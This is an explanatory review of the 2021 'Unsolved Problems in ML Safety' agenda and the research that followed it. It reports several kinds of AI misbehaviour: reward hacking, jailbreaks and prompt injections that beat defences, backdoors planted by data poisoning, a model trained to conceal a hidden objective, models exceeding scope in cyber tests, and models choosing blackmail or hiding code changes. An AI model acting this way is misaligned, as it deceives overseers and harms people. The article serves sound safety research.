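# "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021) and how it revised the study of AI accidents

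## From accidents to hazards: what changed between 2016 and 2021

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* is a research agenda that Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt published in September 2021. It concerns machine learning (ML), the kind of artificial intelligence in which a program learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules engineers wrote by hand. It lists twelve technical problems in four areas: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. In June 2022 Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika followed it with *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, which connects the four areas to a formula for risk and openly discusses existential risk (x-risk), meaning risk that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential.

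*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) revised the agenda of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which had described five problems under the single heading of accidents. Schulman and Steinhardt worked on both papers. The central term changed from "accident" to "hazard". This change brought in attackers, misuse and the institutions that run AI systems, which the 2016 paper had left out.

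### Accidents in the 2016 paper

Amodei and colleagues define an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from an ML system when its designers specify the wrong objective function, are not careful about the learning process, or make other ML-related implementation errors. The objective function is the formula that scores a system's performance, and training adjusts the system to score higher. Public discussion of AI accidents had focused on superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals. Amodei and colleagues thought this led to imprecise speculation, and that practical problems with existing methods were enough to justify studying accidents.

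"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) sorts accidents by where the process went wrong and illustrates each kind with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. In the first kind, the designer has written down the wrong objective, so even perfect learning from unlimited data ends in harm. The robot might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster (negative side effects), or switch off its own vision because its reward depends on finding no mess (reward hacking). In the second kind, the designer can judge the robot's behaviour correctly but can't do so often. The robot could learn which objects to throw out by asking the office staff whether they have lost anything, but it can't ask about every object it finds. Getting good behaviour out of such infrequent checks is the problem of scalable oversight. In the third kind, the objective is right but the robot learns badly, because the data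 are scarce or badly chosen or the model is too simple for the task. A robot that learns by trial and error might push a wet mop into an electrical outlet (safe exploration). It might also carry habits that worked in an office onto a factory floor where they are dangerous. That problem is called robustness to distributional shift, where the shift is the difference between the conditions of training and those of use.

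All five problems begin with a shortcoming in how people built or trained the system. Amodei and colleagues strongly support work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but they leave those topics aside as a different class of problem.

### What the 2021 definition lets in

Hendrycks and colleagues define ML safety research as work intended to make adopting ML more beneficial to society, with an emphasis on long-term risks and on long-tail risks, which come from rare and extreme events. Without that emphasis, the definition would cover almost any useful engineering, such as a better translation program. They narrow it by concentrating on cases where they expect greater capabilities to reduce safety, or where a problem seems likely to become harder within the decade.

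This definition doesn't require a mistake, and the word "accident" fits the new material less well further down the list. An attack on a model is a borderline case. When the writer of a malicious program alters it until a neural network no longer flags it, the network's designers did not intend the result, and their weak detector could loosely be called an implementation error. Misuse is harder to call an accident. A model that helps someone plan a cyberattack does what its user asks, and the user intends the harm. The word does not fit hazards from the deployment setting at all, because the model may have no flaw. Hendrycks and colleagues draw a comparison with nuclear weapons in the Cold War, a dependable technology that misunderstanding and political turbulence made dangerous several times.

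The same widening appears in an appendix, where the paper adapts a risk framework from the US Department of Defense and marks which risks each research problem addresses: those to a single ML system, to the organisation operating it, to wider institutions and society, and to all of these in future. Better decision making by leaders is marked as reducing every kind of risk except those to the ML system itself. In 2016, a problem whose solution leaves the system unchanged would not have counted as a safety problem.

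Hendrycks and colleagues write that robustness and parts of alignment extend the earlier list's themes, that they kept problems that remain unsolved, and that they added others created by recent progress in ML. They do not match the two lists problem by problem, but the lists correspond roughly as follows.

| Area in 2021 | Problem in 2021 | Nearest problem in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Black Swans and tail risks (rare, extreme events) | Distributional shift |
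| Robustness | Adversarial robustness (attacks on a model) | None of the five |
| Monitoring | Anomaly detection | Distributional shift |
| Monitoring | Representative outputs (calibrated, honest answers) | None, though calibration on unfamiliar data touches distributional shift |
| Monitoring | Hidden model functionality (backdoors, unforeseen abilities) | None |
| Alignment | Value learning | No heading; part of the general trouble with wrong objectives |
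| Alignment | Translating values to action | No heading |
| Alignment | Proxy gaming | Reward hacking, with traces of scalable oversight |
| Alignment | Value clarification | None |
| Alignment | Unintended consequences | Negative side effects, with traces of safe exploration |
| Systemic safety | ML for cybersecurity | None |
| Systemic safety | Informed decision making | None |

Two of the 2016 problems, safe exploration and scalable oversight, lost their headings, though neither problem had gone away. Under unintended consequences, "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" suggests that researchers teach systems to keep within constraints and act cautiously, and it cites a benchmark for safe exploration. Under proxy gaming, it takes up scalable oversight, proposing that future systems verify statements that people could not check in a reasonable time, perhaps through an adversarial process of truth-finding.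 It cites a proposal for debate between AI systems that Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both co-wrote the 2016 paper, had helped to write. Safe exploration most likely lost its heading because it belongs to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Hendrycks has explained that most ML researchers do not work in that field and that much safety research does not need its terms.

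### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

The vocabulary that replaced "accident" comes from older branches of safety engineering. Hendrycks and Mazeika define a hazard as a source of danger with the potential to harm. Exposure is the extent to which people, property or systems face a hazard, and vulnerability is their susceptibility to its damaging effects. The three combine in what the authors call a notional equation:

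Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

"Hazard" here means the hazard's severity and prevalence. The multiplication sign means only that the factors interact, so the equation is a way of sorting remedies and doesn't give a number by itself. A driver reduces the hazard of a crash by slowing down, the exposure by choosing safer roads, and the vulnerability by wearing a seatbelt. The equation covers one hazard at a time. The expected risk over many hazards is the sum of their risks, each weighted by the hazard's probability.

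A footnote in the 2021 paper already contains the idea in a slightly different form. Hendrycks and colleagues define risk there as the prevalence of a hazard, multiplied by exposure to it and by its harmful effect, and they illustrate three of their four research areas with a wet floor. Systemic safety is like a fan that lowers the risk by drying the floor faster. Monitoring is like warning signs, which reduce exposure if people heed them and keep off the floor. Robustness is like the sturdiness of young adults, who are at less risk than the elderly because a fall does them less damage. For alignment, they say only that it makes systems inherently less hazardous, though a tile that keeps its grip when wet could serve as an example.

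In the 2022 version, robustness reduces vulnerability, monitoring reduces exposure, and alignment reduces the prevalence and severity of hazards inherent in a model. Systemic safety reduces all three factors for hazards in the model's surroundings, so it is defined by location rather than by a single factor. The fan, for example, reduces the hazard itself by drying the floor, so it would seem to belong with alignment. It counts as systemic safety because it is separate from the floor.

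It is also not entirely clear whose vulnerability the equation refers to. In the wet floor example, people are vulnerable. In robustness research it is usually the model, which an attacker or a freak event causes to fail, and the people behind it suffer the consequences. In a later talk, *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, Hendrycks speaks of reducing vulnerabilities "inside of models" but of reducing "our exposure" to hazards. *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment* (2023), a survey of risk-assessment frameworks, makes the same split, defining exposure in terms of the people, property and systems within a hazard's reach and vulnerability in terms of the AI system. The model is the source of the hazard in alignment and what the hazard affects in robustness, and a single misbehaving system can easily be both. The equation still works if one specifies who or what is in danger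 from each hazard.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also extend the equation by dividing it by the ability to cope, meaning the ability to recover after harm has happened. They argue that this ability may be zero if people lose control of a strong AI system, and that the risk of an existential catastrophe is infinite because such catastrophes are permanent by definition. The argument makes more sense as a reason to put prevention ahead of recovery where recovery is impossible than as a calculation. It is hard to take literally when the formula's other operations are only notional, and a formula that returned infinity for every existential risk could not help a researcher rank those risks when choosing a project.

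The names of the areas changed as these ideas settled. arXiv lists five versions of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, dated from 28 September 2021 to 16 June 2022. The summary that Hendrycks wrote soon after the first version calls the fourth area "External Safety", while the last version calls it "Systemic Safety". The wording still varied in June 2022. The abstract in the last version describes alignment as "steering ML systems" and systemic safety as "reducing deployment hazards", while the abstract on the arXiv listing describes them as "reducing inherent model hazards" and "reducing systemic hazards". The listing is closer to the 2022 paper, which came out the same month, and it shows that the authors fitted the areas to the equation after drawing them up.

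### Why the authors thought the work urgent

Hendrycks and colleagues first argue that safety work should start early. They cite a 1984 report for the Department of Defense, by F. R. Frola and C. O. Miller, which estimated that about 75% of the most critical safety decisions are made early in a system's development. The figure comes from a study of aircraft acquisition and counts decisions rather than the harm that follows from them. It may not carry over to machine learning, since a developer can retrain a model far more easily than an air force can redesign an airframe. Their other example is the Internet, which its designers built as an academic tool without considering security. Decades of patches have left its defences complicated and incomplete. They add that faults in safety methods take time to find, even when experts have checked the methods. Kempe's peer-reviewed proof of the four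 colour theorem, on how many colours a map needs, went unchallenged for years before someone found the flaw.

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" next argues that ordinary software engineering will not be enough to make ML safe. A programmer can read a conventional program, divide it into modules, trace an error to one of them and correct it with a few lines. A neural network's behavior depends on a mass of learned numbers, its weights, which no one can read in that way. Success on the cases testers try is weak evidence that the network will work on others. Safety methods for electromechanical hardware did not carry over to the problems that software raised, and the authors expect software methods to fall short for ML in the same way.

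"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" also argues that safety can't be left to the market or regulators. Its example is the Boeing 737 MAX. The paper says Boeing kept unsafe design choices to keep pace with its competitors and put pressure on inspectors, and two crashes within five months killed 346 people. Strong regulation tends to arrive only after such a disaster, and lobbying or fear of foreign rivals can delay it further. If researchers already had solutions, regulators could ask for more. This argument best explains why the paper lists problems for researchers instead of making recommendations to companies.

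OpenAI's language model GPT-3 also unexpectedly gained the ability to do arithmetic as it grew larger, though Hendrycks and colleagues note that it was not explicitly trained to do so. Hidden functionality is on the list of problems partly because designers will find it hard to make a model safe if they do not know what it can do. Hendrycks recalled in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research by Rohin Shah, that he had begun collecting ideas for the document five years earlier. He thought a version written in the autumn of 2020 would have been "far more confused", because he needed about a year after GPT-3 to reorient himself.

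### The intended readers, and how many followed

In the same note, Hendrycks says that he and his co-authors wrote for the ML research community at large and avoided the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that matches people across most tasks) because research on AGI alone was a nonstarter for most academics. They kept existential risk implicit or wrote "permanent catastrophe" instead, a phrase that appears in the appendix, in the scale they use to rate each problem's importance. In a later forum post, Hendrycks and a co-author repeated that much of the academic audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk.

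He reasoned that the twelve problems needed thousands of researchers, far more than could come from the effective altruism movement, where much of the discussion of AI risk had taken place. He wanted "over one third of the ML research community" to work on safety, and he thought interesting problems and professional prestige would attract them but philosophical argument would not. In the newsletter, he spelled out connections that the paper leaves vague. For instance, honest outputs are a defence against a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well only until it is powerful enough to stop doing so. Someone who reads only the paper may therefore be puzzled that problems as ordinary as calibration rank so high.

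The clearest sign that the approach influenced institutions is a programme at the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic research. Its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), offered $20 million over two years. The opening sentence follows the first line of the 2021 abstract almost phrase by phrase, from systems that "rapidly increase in size" to their use in high-stakes settings. According to *USD20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, a post on a forum for alignment researchers, the call came after a year of negotiation. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, contributed $5 million under its programme on potential risks from advanced AI, but the call's description of its aims doesn't mention AGI or existential risk, which was also the paper's tactic.

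The NSF adopted only part of the agenda, however. Its call excludes research on securing systems against adversaries, one of the two robustness problems, and work that improves safety only as a by-product of better standard performance. The NSF announced $10.9 million in awards for eleven projects, which leaned towards self-driving cars, robots, power systems and guarantees for reinforcement learning. Two dealt explicitly with generative AI. One project, at the University of Pennsylvania and Berkeley, studies the trade-off between a system's safety and the data it collects by acting. This is close to safe exploration, which "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" had dropped as a heading.

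Safety research has grown quickly as a share of ML research. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* covers every paper that the three leading ML conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted from 2019 through 2026. A language model read each title and abstract and classed 2,328 papers, or 4.2% of the total, as AI safety. The yearly share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. The 2026 share is about a quarter of the one-third Hendrycks hoped for, though he was counting researchers, not papers.

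In 2024 Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported that safety made up 2% of all AI research, a figure from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO). ETO's next update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, found an especially big jump in 2023 but still described safety research as a small part of the field. Yet ETO's country table, *AI safety*, lists 11,829 safety articles from American organisations between 2019 and 2024, a 21% share, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. The conference count has fewer than 2,400 over a longer period. Most of that gap must come from the far larger body of literature that ETO searches, though how each study defines safety surely matters too. None of the counts can separate the effect of one agenda from that of ChatGPT and the public alarm that followed.

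Later work has adopted the language of risk more readily than the division into four areas. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one AI developer's safety framework, which scores each hazard from 1 to 64 by multiplying its likelihood, its severity and a term for how easily people can observe it. The framework actually calculates a product that had been only notional, and it makes detection a separate factor, whereas Hendrycks and Mazeika treat detection as a way of reducing exposure. Both approaches draw on older risk management, so the similarity doesn't necessarily mean that anyone copied the 2021 paper. The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which an international group of researchers drew up in 2025, divides the field by stages of a system's life into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after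 deployment. Robustness and alignment both fall under development, while monitoring is split between assessment, which includes searching for dangerous abilities before release, and control, which includes detecting anomalies in a running system.

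## Robustness and monitoring: withstanding hazards and noticing them

Five of the twelve problems belong to robustness and monitoring, and the first is how to withstand rare events.

### Rare events

A self-driving car has to recognise stop signs in many forms. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a sign may be tilted, half hidden or displayed on an LED panel. A driver should ignore some signs, such as one on a shirt, on an open gate or held upside down by a traffic officer. Each case is rare, but there are a great many of them, a pattern statisticians call a long tail.

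"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" argued that more data would not be enough, because models trained on Internet data and petabytes of driving data still failed in unusual road scenes. It also considered human-level robustness too low a target, since people had coped badly with the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19. It called on researchers to simulate extreme events, including ones where a system's own actions feed back into its surroundings, and to build models that keep adapting after release.

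Engineers often count reliability in nines. If a system succeeds with probability p, its number of nines is

k = −log10(1 − p)

Reliability of 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three, and each further nine means a tenth as many failures. The scale shows how much percentages that look similar can differ. A car that meets fifty stop signs a day and handles 99.9% of them correctly gets one wrong about every twenty days. With five nines, or 99.999%, it would get one wrong about every five and a half years.

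By this measure, the best language models of late 2026 are less dependable than their results in advanced mathematics might suggest. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly, or 1.4 to 1.7 nines. When they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants, they averaged 85.8%, or about 0.85 nines. The same models scored 100% when one success in several tries was enough, so they had the ability but didn't apply it dependably.

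Some of the drop is simple arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The scores also probably exaggerate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because the researchers kept a seed question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. For the stop-sign problem, it matters more that visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers and that extra reasoning helped much less there than on text.

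Driverless cars offer a more direct test of the 2021 claim. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports Waymo's own figures for more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and in 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or worse. An 82% cut adds about 0.75 nines to human drivers' reliability, and a 95% cut adds 1.3.

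California nevertheless barred the cars from freeways on 11 November 2026. Three of them had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 six days earlier, and in San Francisco another had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept its cars running on city streets.

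The crash record and the ban are compatible. Crash rates average over mostly ordinary driving, where Waymo seems much safer than people, while the freeway incidents happened in rare situations. The patrol cars closely resemble the officer with the upside-down sign, since in both cases someone with authority has suspended the usual rule and the car has to detect this. This was the second pause of the year. After similar incidents in May, Waymo made corrections and resumed freeway rides from late July, but its cars kept entering closures. The fix failed even though the company knew exactly what it had to correct and had hundreds of millions of miles of experience to draw on, which is fairly good evidence that data alone is not enough.

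Three cars also made the same mistake at the same closure. Human drivers err more or less independently, but cars that run the same software can all share a blind spot, and an average crash rate does not reveal this. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's constant changes to its cars and software make it hard to draw firm conclusions from past miles. He thinks robotaxis will need to be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand, which is close to what Hendrycks and colleagues said about human-level robustness.

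### Attackers

A construction closure is not designed to fool a car. An attacker can search for exactly the input on which a model fails.

In 2021 most research on such attacks dealt with one simplified case. The attacker takes an input that the model classifies correctly, such as a photograph, and adds a change δ that must satisfy

‖δ‖p ≤ ε

The left side is the p-norm, which measures the size of the change, and ε is the limit. With p = ∞, for example, no pixel may change by more than ε. If ε is small, a person sees no difference. The limit makes the problem precise enough that researchers can sometimes prove that no permitted change will fool a given model.

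Hendrycks and colleagues thought the field risked focusing too heavily on this case, because real attackers have no reason to respect the limit. A malicious program doesn't need to resemble a harmless one as long as it gets past the detector, and someone trying to evade a copyright filter can visibly alter an image. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* therefore calls for work on visible attacks and on attacks whose form the defender doesn't know beforehand. It also lists some advantages for defenders that researchers had neglected. A company can keep its model private and limit how often outsiders query it, a car can compare pictures from several cameras, and a defence can change while it is in use.

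Language models have strengthened the case for a broader definition. Chatbot users can send any text, so a limit on the size of a change means little. The main threats are jailbreaks, which get a model to give help it should refuse, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve recent defences against these threats. The developers of most had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but such tests typically use fixed lists of known attacks or weak automated searches. Nasr and colleagues used considerable resources to adapt their attacks to each defence, and got past most of the twelve more than 90% of the time. The 2021 paper, which Carlini co-wrote, had described defences as struggling to keep pace with attacks, and they still were four years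 later.

Nines of reliability can mislead here because the formula treats p as a fixed property of the system, while an attacker who finds one failing input can reuse it. A filter might stop 99.9% of randomly sampled harmful requests but none from a person who has found the gap. However, Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers more time and skill than most criminals would have. A defence that makes attacks slow and expensive still has some value, particularly if the provider notices the repeated attempts.

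### Alarms

Anomaly detection is meant to notice such attempts by looking for events unlike those a system normally meets. Hendrycks and colleagues drew on the example of organisations that run nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are relatively good at avoiding catastrophes. A detector for such an organisation needs high recall, meaning that it catches a large share of the real hazards, and a low false alarm rate. People who receive too many false alarms stop paying attention to alarms, a problem known as alarm fatigue.

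When hazards are rare, even a small false alarm rate causes trouble. If a share h of all actions is hazardous, and the detector has recall r and false alarm rate f, then the share of alarms that are real is

rh / (rh + f(1 − h))

Suppose that AI agents take a million actions a day and ten of them are hazardous. A detector with 99% recall and a 1% false alarm rate catches nearly all ten, but it raises about 10,000 false alarms, so only one alarm in a thousand is real. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, checking them all takes more than 200 people working eight-hour days. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% leaves about 100 false alarms, which about two people could handle. Raising recall from 99% to 100% would catch one more hazard every ten days and would not reduce the workload.

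In 2026, the AI company Anthropic searched on a larger scale for cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth.

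The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. It first searched them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. One person working eight hours a day would need more than 500 years to read these at ten minutes each, so Claude did the second stage. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Finding all four again is only weak evidence that the scan works. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen, and Anthropic already knew about these four when it ran the wider scan. Using Claude to check Claude's transcripts is also risky because the reviewer may share the blind spots of the model under review. Detection also came late. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted detectors that could trigger a fail-safe while something was going wrong, but the fourth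 incident dated from January and came to light only after the company found the missing transcripts in August.

Deliberate misuse is harder to catch than these incidents were, because malicious users have a reason to choose methods that don't resemble earlier misuse. Developers can measure recall only on hazards they know about, so the 99% in the example above would be of little use for predicting recall on a new kind of attack.

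### Calibrated, truthful and honest outputs

Someone overseeing a model has to decide when to trust it and when to override it. This is easier if the model's outputs accurately reflect what it knows. Hendrycks and colleagues call such outputs "representative." They treat calibration as one part of the problem and honesty and truthfulness as the other.

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. When a calibrated model predicts a 70% chance of rain, it rains 70% of the time. Calibration doesn't require much knowledge. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

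A statement is truthful if it matches the world and honest if it matches what the speaker believes. A doctor who sincerely recommends a useless treatment is honest but has said something untrue. A witness who tries to lie but has the facts wrong may tell the truth by accident. The difference matters for AI because more knowledge can make a model more truthful without making it more honest. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* cites cases in which larger language models repeated more misconceptions, and others in which models gave worse answers when they knew how to give better ones. Only the second kind is clearly a failure of honesty, since a model that repeats a misconception may have absorbed it from its training data.

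Honesty is also harder to test, because nobody can directly look up what a model believes. Hendrycks and colleagues propose checking for inconsistency, reasoning that a model that contradicts itself must have asserted something it doesn't believe. That doesn't seem to follow, because a model may have no settled belief on a question. The models that Kelly and colleagues tested often answered an easy question correctly and a nearly identical one incorrectly, with no apparent reason to deceive anyone. In such cases, inconsistency shows that a model is unreliable, but not whether it is honest.

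Calibration is easier to measure, and language models have been poorly calibrated on hard questions. For *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a test of expert knowledge that Hendrycks helped to organise, Phan, Gatti and colleagues asked models to state their confidence along with each answer. The models they first tested, from 2024 and early 2025, got few answers right but were usually confident, and all had calibration errors above 70%. The error is roughly the typical gap between stated confidence and actual success. The models are probably better calibrated in ordinary use, because the organisers selected questions that earlier models got wrong. But the result does apply to calibration on material unlike the training data, which Hendrycks and colleagues considered the greater challenge.

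Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace part of this overconfidence to the way people grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with any chance p of being right then does better on average by guessing. They suggest telling the model a confidence threshold t and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The expected score from answering is then

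p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs nine points, and a model gains by answering only if it is more than 90% likely to be right. The change would cost test designers very little, though it rewards a model for knowing when to abstain and doesn't check whether its other stated probabilities are accurate.

### Hidden functions

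A model can also have hidden functions that its ordinary outputs never reveal, and someone may have put them there on purpose. A backdoored model behaves normally except when it encounters a trigger chosen by an attacker. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* gives the example of a facial recognition system that lets anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery into a building. Attackers can insert a backdoor by changing the model's weights or by planting material in its training data. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that planting material was getting easier as developers trained on uncurated text and images from the Internet.

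Later experiments support the warning. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 planted documents were enough to insert a simple backdoor in models of very different sizes. The attack worked even though the largest model had trained on over twenty times as much clean data as the smallest. The backdoor in their main experiment only made a model produce gibberish, and more harmful behaviour may be harder to plant.

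Other hidden functions appear without anyone intending them. After one image model's release, for example, users discovered that its pictures improved markedly when they added to a request the words "generated by Unreal Engine", a video game engine. Hendrycks and colleagues worried more about abilities that would resist detection. They cited simple self-copying programs, called digital organisms, that evolved to "play dead" when researchers were monitoring them, and Volkswagen's cars, which the company built to evade emissions monitoring.

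*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* mainly proposed testing the detectors by planting a flaw in a model and seeing whether auditors could find it, ideally in a contest between attackers and auditors. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran a study of this kind at Anthropic, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit known errors in the automated scoring systems that developers use in training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the hidden objective, using methods that included searching the training data and examining the model's internal workings. The fourth team, which could only send the model queries and read its replies, did not. Outside evaluators often have no more access than that. The study also covers only one flaw, designed by the researchers,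 and the auditors knew there was something to find, which auditors of a real model don't know.

Hendrycks and colleagues also suggested that large research groups scan their models for hazardous abilities, and this has become routine. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before release for its ability to carry out AI research. The assessment was only partly independent. METR ran some tests of its own over ten business days, but it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

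Testing can itself create hazards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave the earlier Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The institute no longer allows internet access by default in such tests.

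People still dispute how much a company can conclude from all this testing. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it has missed. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic also says it could be wrong because hidden abilities may be stronger than it believes, abilities may change suddenly with scale, and models may recognise tests more often than it thinks, which is the same problem as with the organisms that played dead. In an earlier review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) had already doubted that Anthropic's alignment assessment was sensitive enough, for the last of these reasons.

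In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and drew only on the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to redact the review but did not. If the risk is low mainly because capabilities are limited, that reassurance will weaken as models become more capable unless detection also improves.

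## Alignment and systemic safety: hazards in the model and in its surroundings

Robustness deals with what happens to a model, monitoring with what people can see of it, and alignment with the goals it pursues. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* uses "alignment" to mean research on giving a system good objectives and having it pursue them safely. In 2022 Hendrycks and a co-author described alignment as reducing hazards inherent in a model, which arise when it pursues the wrong goals "explicitly or operationally". The word "operationally" matters because a model can end up pursuing a goal that nobody wrote down.

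A company can also choose a bad goal. Hendrycks and colleagues mention firms that told customers cigarettes were healthy, and they doubt that an economy geared towards wealth will produce AI with good aims by default. Better training methods can't fix a bad choice of goal. The paper's five alignment problems are about getting a machine to pursue a worthwhile goal after somebody has chosen one.

### Learning values and acting on them

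A video site can easily count clicks and hours watched, but it is harder to measure whether its viewers are better off. Value learning is the attempt to build better measures of things such as wellbeing and fairness. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest training models to estimate how pleasant people would find a situation, and to recognise moral questions on which people sharply disagree. Hendrycks later argued for modelling goods such as friendship, knowledge and autonomy instead of preferences about particular tasks, like which of two book summaries a reader prefers. His reason was that these goods would still matter in a greatly changed world.

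A system that represents values well may still not act on them. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" compares such a system to a sociopath, who can know what is right without being motivated to do it. Wellbeing is also hard to optimise, because what pleases people in the short term may leave them worse off in the long term, and researchers can't quickly test a system that has to plan that far ahead.

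Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this gap between values and action at Anthropic. Their tests put a model in a fictional dilemma where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Models that chose blackmail often noted in their reasoning that the act might count as blackmail, then went ahead. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of trials on average. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resisted a similar temptation reduced the rate only to 15%. When the transcripts also showed the AI reasoning about its ethics, the rate fell to about 3%.

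Kutasov and colleagues tried a less obvious approach, training the model on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave careful advice. Three million tokens (word fragments) of this material worked as well as about 85 million tokens of transcripts resembling the test. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, since the rate stayed at 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for it.

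Teaching a model to explain good choices thus changed its own choices, which is encouraging for anyone worried that a model could understand ethics without acting on it. Training on dilemmas like those in the test generalized less well. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Anthropic later searched a wider range of simulated deployments and still found agents altering records and hiding a code change. Kutasov and colleagues also do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating.

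### Proxy gaming

Proxy gaming means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while failing to achieve the goal itself. In one boat-racing game, an AI agent got a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats, without finishing the race. A programmer who sees this can rewrite the scoring rule. The problem is harder when the score comes from a neural network, as it often does for language models. Developers collect pairs of answers, ask people which they prefer, and train a network called a reward model to predict their choices. They then train the language model to produce answers the reward model scores highly.

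*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* treats the exploitation of a learned reward model as a case of adversarial attack. A reward model trained on limited data will overrate some answers. Training a second network to maximise the score is a search for high-scoring answers, and the longer it runs, the more of the overrated ones it finds. This requires no hostile intent, because training selects for high scores whether or not they are deserved. A reward model therefore has to be accurate on the inputs that optimisation leads to, which is close to what adversarial robustness means for an image classifier.

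Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy rates highest. They checked the results against the gold score.

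They measured the amount of optimisation by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from where it started. With d as the square root of that divergence, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

The constant α describes how quickly optimisation raises the gold score at first, and β how strongly it lowers the score later. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at α²/4β when d = α/2β, and the entire gain is gone by twice that distance. The proxy score kept climbing after the gold score began to fall, so a developer who watched only the proxy would have seen steady progress. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

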